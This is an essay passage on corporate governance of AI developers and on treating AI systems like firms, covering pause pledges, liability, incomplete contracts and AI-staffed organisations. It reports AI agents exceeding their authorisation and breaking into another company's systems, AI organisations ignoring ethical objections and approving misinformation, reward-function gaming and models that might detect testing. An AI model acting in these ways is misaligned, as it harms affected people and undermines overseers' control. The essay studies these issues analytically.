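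In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It said it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, could challenge the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed that October, turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares but could appoint and remove the company's directors.

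The attorneys general also obtained a condition that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a benefit corporation's directors, who must balance the public's interests against shareholders'. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the release of a model. Critics such as Public Citizen, an American consumer group, doubted that the nonprofit would be independent enough to use these powers, partly because almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board. Their doubt is reasonable, but outsiders with legal authority still made the company keep part of a promise it had planned to drop.

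### Anthropic's trust and the pledge to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Two years later, it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and gain the right, over time, to choose most of its directors. Like the Danish foundations, the trust gives power to people who don't profit from the business, but it is easier to undo because a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Sceptics answered that it would let the investors take back control when the trust started to cost them money.

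Anthropic made its best-known promise in the same month, September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy divided models into levels by how dangerous they might be, described the safeguards each level needed, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, but didn't need the trust's agreement.

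In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would continue and set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

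Anthropic's reasoning could well be right, since someone who cooperates alone in a prisoner's dilemma loses out and may achieve nothing. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and its original pledge would have been much weaker if it had applied only when nobody else was close behind. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, while one in a tight race is under the most pressure to cut corners. The condition therefore releases a company from its pledge when the public would most want it to stop.

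Anthropic may have learned between 2023 and 2026, for example, that other developers and governments were not going to adopt similar rules. A promise that can never change may do harm, like the imaginary founder's promise to insulate his buildings with asbestos. But a company that had grown tired of its promise would give the same explanation, so outsiders can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with. The people the pledge was meant to protect had no say in the decision.

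### Promises that cost something

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor sample of companies because they made unusually public moral promises in an industry with enormous sums at stake and many reporters covering it. Broken promises attract press coverage, while a company that turns down a profitable but harmful deal usually tells nobody. These cases therefore can't show how often companies keep their word. We also can't tell whether Google behaved better for having a motto, because we can't observe the same company without one. But a few cases are enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that competition always makes AI companies choose profit over their promises.

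The same month it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it allow all lawful uses of its models. It wanted contractual guarantees that the military wouldn't use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government stopped using Anthropic's products and called the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Altman later admitted the timing had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

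Anthropic lost an important customer and the government's goodwill by refusing, and it had a choice, since other companies accepted similar terms. The refusal may also have helped it recruit. More than 900 Google employees publicly asked their own company to support Anthropic's position, and AI developers compete to hire people like them. Still, few companies would start a dispute with the Pentagon to improve their recruitment.

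One likely reason Anthropic kept one expensive promise and dropped another in the same month is that keeping them had very different consequences. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon as a customer and remain a leading AI developer, but it might not have remained one if it had stopped training new models for a year while others continued. The limits on military use were also specific, so signing the contract would have broken them publicly on a definite day, whereas a company can fail to pause without taking any particular action.

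In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Outsiders wouldn't have known about those results if OpenAI had released the model and kept quiet, which is some evidence that it didn't act only for show.

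But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking abilities, and by September a senator was investigating. A model that exceeds its authority is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, since a customer whose files it deletes will want compensation. The delay would be good evidence that the restructured nonprofit had real power if the Foundation's safety committee had insisted on it against the wishes of managers. If the demand had come from the company's lawyers, the delay would mainly show that the threat of liability makes companies more careful.

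### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after the news about Astra, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", which raises the question of whether a corporation can have moral obligations or only the people who sign on its behalf can.

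In 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half of the maximum, though OpenAI scored 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17%. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where secrecy can be sensible, but outsiders can't use undisclosed precautions to judge whether a company has kept its word.

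An external auditor could improve on this by checking what companies don't publish. How much an auditor would help depends on who chooses it, who sees its findings, and what happens to a company that ignores them. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". If a company refuses to show Clayton its auditor's report, it will have broken a promise, but the accord doesn't make that illegal. The government has other ways to put pressure on a company, but when it used them against Anthropic in February, it was punishing the company for keeping its promise.

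## What firms show about AI, and firms staffed by AI

The White House accord relies on familiar ways of governing companies, such as external audits. Whether these methods would also work on AI systems depends partly on how much those systems resemble companies. Robert Miles notes that people who accept the resemblance draw very different conclusions from it. Some say firms are the real danger and want to control them much more tightly or even abolish them. Others say firms have made people much richer with fairly minor side effects, so AI will probably be no worse. Still others think societies have learned to keep firms under reasonable control and could apply the same lessons to AI.

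### The real danger, or nothing to worry about

On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or sufficiently improbable. For example, tobacco companies sell a product that kills millions of people a year, and no AI system has done anything comparable. Those deaths are a good reason to regulate tobacco companies, but the comparison isn't evidence of what a much more capable AI would do.

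Yudkowsky's charge applies only to people who use one danger to dismiss the other. A person can consistently worry about both, especially since firms are building the most capable AI systems. If a developer's decisions favour revenue over safety, its AI systems will probably be less safe.

He calls the reassuring conclusion a case of "precedented therefore harmless", which is one form of his "harmless supernova fallacy". An exploding star is a hot object, and people live safely with hot objects such as ovens, but that doesn't make an exploding star safe. People can easily make a similar mistake with the word "superintelligence", because they use it both for a company that designs better aircraft than any one engineer could and for a hypothetical machine that outthinks all of humanity.

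Firms have been manageable partly because they think no faster than the people around them. An advanced AI might think much faster, improve its own algorithms and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, while a firm can add brainpower only by hiring people and getting them to talk to one another. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as people do, a two-month lead over the next project amounts to more than 160 years of human thought.

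But Yudkowsky makes his charge conditional on these differences being real and relevant. Someone who compares AI with firms because they expect AI to improve gradually, with many systems of similar ability keeping one another in check, disagrees with him about the facts but isn't committing a fallacy. He is also comparing firms with an extreme case, a machine whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips, and present AI systems are much less capable and less single-minded.

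Another weakness of the reassuring conclusion is that firms didn't become tolerable by themselves. Governments spent more than a century adding safety laws, inspectors and liability, often after a disaster. Even if AI systems turn out to be no worse than firms, they may need as much law as firms do.

### Holding an AI system responsible

List thinks group agents are AI systems, with people instead of electronics as their hardware. On this view, a court that holds a company responsible is already holding a kind of AI responsible.

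His example of why we might want to do this is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures and was sloppy "from top to bottom". Yet nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where an agent does something a human would be responsible for, but no human is fully responsible for it. Blaming the company itself would have helped to close the gap.

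An autonomous AI system could create the same kind of responsibility gap if it hurt someone even though its designers, owners and operators had all taken reasonable care. List compares them to the parents of an adult, who helped make her who she is but usually aren't responsible for what she does. The people behind an AI system are responsible for how they designed, approved or operated it, but their combined responsibility may be less than we would expect a person to bear for the same harm.

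A responsibility gap doesn't show that the AI itself is responsible, since a hurricane can also do damage that is nobody's fault. List says an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and controls what it does. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these conditions or a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. He would apply much the same test to powerful firms, which would need procedures for making and following moral judgments before they could get an operating licence. Delaware lets a firm incorporate for any lawful activity and doesn't require it to be able to make moral judgments.

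Developers could try to meet the test by writing moral rules into a system or by training it on examples of good decisions. List thinks rules are easier to check in advance but very hard to write, while training may capture human judgment better but is harder to verify. Firms have a similar choice between writing a longer code of conduct and hiring people with good judgment. List also mentions a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could learn how a system reached a harmful decision. For purposes where nobody can build a moral AI, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault.

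*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that his condition is too demanding. Human doctors make many mistakes, and a medical AI could make fewer without being able to make moral judgments. Banning it would hurt patients, and regulators can test such a system and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The reply also argues that strict liability is unfair here. The gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so assigning the rest of the responsibility to someone punishes a person who, by assumption, doesn't deserve it.

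If strict liability applied only to AI, it could also discourage firms from using AI that makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose that out of a hundred patients with cancer, a hospital's doctors miss ten and an AI misses six, and that compensation is £100,000 a patient. If the hospital uses the AI, it pays for all six misses, or £600,000. If it uses doctors, it pays only for careless misses, so if two of the ten were careless, it pays £200,000. The hospital would save £400,000 by using doctors, even though they miss four more cancers.

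The reply suggests a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate every patient without blaming anyone. This would remove the hospital's reason to avoid the AI if the scheme also covered doctors' mistakes. It would still need to charge more for systems that make more errors, or developers would gain little by improving them. The reply concedes that such a scheme may not be possible everywhere. It is hard to imagine one for autonomous weapons, for example, because the people most at risk may live in an enemy country, so List's condition seems more reasonable there.

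According to the reply, the most plausible form of strict liability would also just make companies answer for their AI products, which is ordinary corporate responsibility and needs no special theory of AI. That may well be right, but it supports the view that the law of firms is a useful starting point.

### Contracts with gaps in them

Economists have studied a related problem for decades. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to serve the employer's interests, but the worker has his own interests and the employer can't watch him all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI developers have much the same problem. Developers often train a system to score more highly on a reward function, a formula that rates its behaviour. Alignment fails when the formula differs from what people value.

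Suppose a bakery pays its driver a £2 bonus for every delivery that arrives before seven. Between the bakery and the station is a park where people walk their dogs, which the contract doesn't mention. The driver could earn more by cutting across the grass, but he doesn't, because it is illegal, his neighbours would be appalled, and he knows the bakery wouldn't want him to. An AI that drove the van and got two points for each early delivery and nothing for anything else would have no reason to avoid the park.

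Adding the park to the formula isn't enough, because somebody then has to add the school playground too. According to *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), perfect alignment would require what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies what to do in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. They can still work because they have a "supporting external structure". In the driver's case, this includes the law, local custom and his own sense of what his employer would want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions by consulting this structure, as people do.

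This looks more achievable than it did in 2018, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and can usually explain why a driver should stay out of the park. But the research on psychopaths suggests that someone can know a norm and give it no weight. Unlike a language model, the driver could also lose their licence and would have to face the neighbours.

Even people stop filling the gaps in their instructions if the incentives are strong enough. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, who had demanding sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, though they all presumably knew that a "sale" required a customer who wanted to buy something. The bank agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion to settle the resulting investigations. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had explained in 1991 that if an employer can measure only some of a worker's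 duties, a large bonus for those duties draws effort away from the others, and a flat wage may work better. The lesson for AI developers is to be careful about training a system very hard on the part of a job that is easy to score.

### What human staff used to prevent

Comparisons between firms and AI systems can no longer safely assume, as they usually do, that the firm has no AI in it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose only human is its founder. One AI agent researches the market by collecting material from websites, another searches patents and builds a prototype, and a third writes forecasts for investors. Nobody supervises them after the founder's first instructions. The agents may have broken the websites' terms, copied someone's invention or misled the investors. Kolt observes that the law doesn't treat the agents as persons, and that it may be hard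 to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own.

Replacing a firm's staff with AI removes some checks on its behavior, including the slowness of human decisions. A human management team may need a week to agree on a new price, which gives competitors and regulators time to respond. AI managers could change ten thousand prices before a regulator had begun to review the first complaint.

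Refusal also works differently when the staff are AI systems. An employee who refuses to do something wrong will remember the request and may tell her colleagues about it. An AI system may keep no memory of the request once its task ends, so the firm can start a new copy and ask again. If each copy has an independent 90% chance of refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies will agree. If the copies all respond in the same way, asking again won't change the answer, but any mistake in judgment will be repeated by every copy.

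Staffing a firm with identical copies of one AI is bad for whistleblowing. If a hundred employees know about a fraud, it will probably come out even if each of them is unlikely to report it, but a hundred copies that always react alike are no more likely to expose it than one. AI systems do sometimes try to report wrongdoing. Anthropic said in 2025 that in some tests its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to email journalists or the authorities about serious misconduct. But while human employees can contact outsiders from their own phones after work, a firm can decide whether its AI staff have any access to the outside world.

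Fear of the law is the other check that depends on people. Unlike a chief executive, an AI manager can't go to prison, and turning it off punishes it only if staying on matters to its goals.

Other limits don't depend on who does the work. A fine costs Acme the same whether its managers are people or programs. Acme's creditors can still claim its factory, customers can leave, and a regulator can withdraw its licence. Delaware law requires directors to be human, though they could approve whatever an AI recommends without reading it.

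### An experiment with AI organisations

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used twelve tasks to test whether staffing a firm with ethical AI systems is enough to make the organisation ethical. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results concern its Claude models.

In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan. The researchers took the scenarios from cases that US agencies had brought against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Its scenario came from the case against Countrywide, a lender that had allegedly discriminated against borrowers to raise its profits. Either a single AI agent wrote the plan after simulating a discussion among consultants, or an organisation of AI managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another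 wrote it.

The other two tasks were for programmers. One was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. The AI programmers in an organisation divided up the work and approved one another's code.

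An AI grader scored the business plans for commercial value and for ethics, judged by how well they followed the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations' plans scored higher on average for commercial value, but single agents' plans scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents, but a gap of 2.27 points remained without them. Human raters who didn't know which plans came from organisations also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

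Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering the whole. The narrow agents ignored emails raising these concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In one of the news tasks, an agent that had written a fairly balanced program approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible, without mentioning the conflict.

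This closely resembles what happens in human firms, but these agents had no careers to protect or bonuses to earn. Dividing up the work and letting members choose whom to write to may therefore be enough for a moral objection to get lost, even without greed or fear. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models learned from human writing and might be imitating how people behave in offices.

The researchers varied the consultancy's structure in ninety ways, which made little difference. Adding reviews alone didn't close the gap either. Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, made much more difference in two of the three settings. The table shows how far organisations' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

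| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that AI organisations always behave worse than single agents, but it does give regulators a good reason to test the whole organisation, since an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

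### Whether AI staff could be more scrupulous than people

Shen and colleagues compared AI organisations with single AI agents, not with human consultants. Human consultants might have done worse, since the scenarios came from things human firms had allegedly done.

Some evidence suggests that AI staff could resist pressure to act unethically. In one version of the sepsis task, researchers told agents they could ignore ethics. Single agents still consistently refused to send patients home when this would endanger their lives, although organisations were more willing to cut costs. An AI agent also has no mortgage to pay and needn't worry that objecting will stop others from hiring it. It would be hard to bribe unless it had goals that money could serve.

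AI staff are also much easier to test. A bank has to hire a job applicant and wait to find out what she would do if her manager asked her to hide a loss. The bank or an inspector could run a copy of an AI through the same situation a thousand times with small variations, though the results might be misleading if the AI could tell it was being tested.

The main difficulty is that firms choose which models to use. If one model refuses to mislead customers and another doesn't, a firm that wants to mislead them will use the second. A scrupulous model protects outsiders only if less scrupulous models are worse at the job, or if the law keeps firms from using them. And if thousands of firms use the same model, its developer's values will matter more than the firms' own. A change to the model could make all those firms more or less careful at once, which no one could do with a million human employees.

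### Companies for AI agents to run

If AI agents are going to act in the economy, courts will need to know which agent did what. This will be hard because a single request may start dozens of copies of several models that work together for twenty minutes and then vanish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose that the law create a new kind of company for this purpose, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it, AI agents would run it, and it would be a legal person like an ordinary company.

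Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and anything an agent did with that certificate would legally be the A-corp's own act. The AI manager could give its subordinates limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The A-corp couldn't excuse itself by blaming a rogue subordinate, as human firms often try to do, because the law wouldn't recognise the subordinate as a separate party. A public register would link each A-corp to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they deal with the public.

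The more ambitious aim is to deter the AI agents themselves. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins. If the twins don't care about each other, punishing one for what the other did deters nobody. If each is happy when either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. Copies of an AI model could be like either pair of twins, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

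Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to resolve this without anyone needing to look inside the AI. Any agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore avoid sharing control with agents whose goals differed from theirs and try not to lose assets to fines. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of money. The survivors would be coherent agents that responded to penalties, and they would generally obey the law even if none of the AIs in them cared about it.

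An A-corp like this would give no weight to the harm it does to others, so it would pollute a river if discovery was unlikely enough. Competition would favour A-corps that pursue their goals consistently, whether or not those goals are good. The A-corp would be a definite entity for the law to act against, but it would have no conscience.

The size of the penalty is also a problem, because Arbel and colleagues would let owners keep limited liability, at least at first. An owner could then put very little money into an A-corp that does something dangerous. They reply that courts can already make owners pay in some cases, and that lawmakers could remove the protection if it proved too generous.

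An owner might also take out all the profits, leaving the AI managers with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues admit this could happen, but suggest that owners may find it worthwhile to pay AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the A-corp's assets on their own goals. Deterring AI agents this way would therefore mean giving them money to spend on goals that perhaps no human chose.

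### If firms no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a larger danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people to do the work. If AI does most of the work, the influence people have through their work fades, even if no AI rebels.

Suppose Acme pays for a clinic in its town because sick workers can't make steel additives. If machines take over the plant, the clinic becomes a cost with no return. Acme's directors may regret closing it, but a competitor without a clinic can charge less. Residents can't strike to keep it open, because they no longer work at the plant. They can still ask the government for help, but the government now gets most of its taxes from companies like Acme and very little from residents.

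Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed this up. They answer that someone will profit from automation in any case, and without A-corps the profits may go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, or to everyone. People could also still vote to keep AI out of critical sectors or to limit the size of A-corps that lack a good record.

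This answer assumes that voters will keep their power over governments, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Countries that depend on oil are an imperfect comparison, since their governments also get much of their money without needing most people's work. Many of these governments largely ignore their citizens. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. If AI-staffed firms have a similar effect on governments, much may depend on whether people set the rules for taxing and controlling these firms while governments still need human workers.
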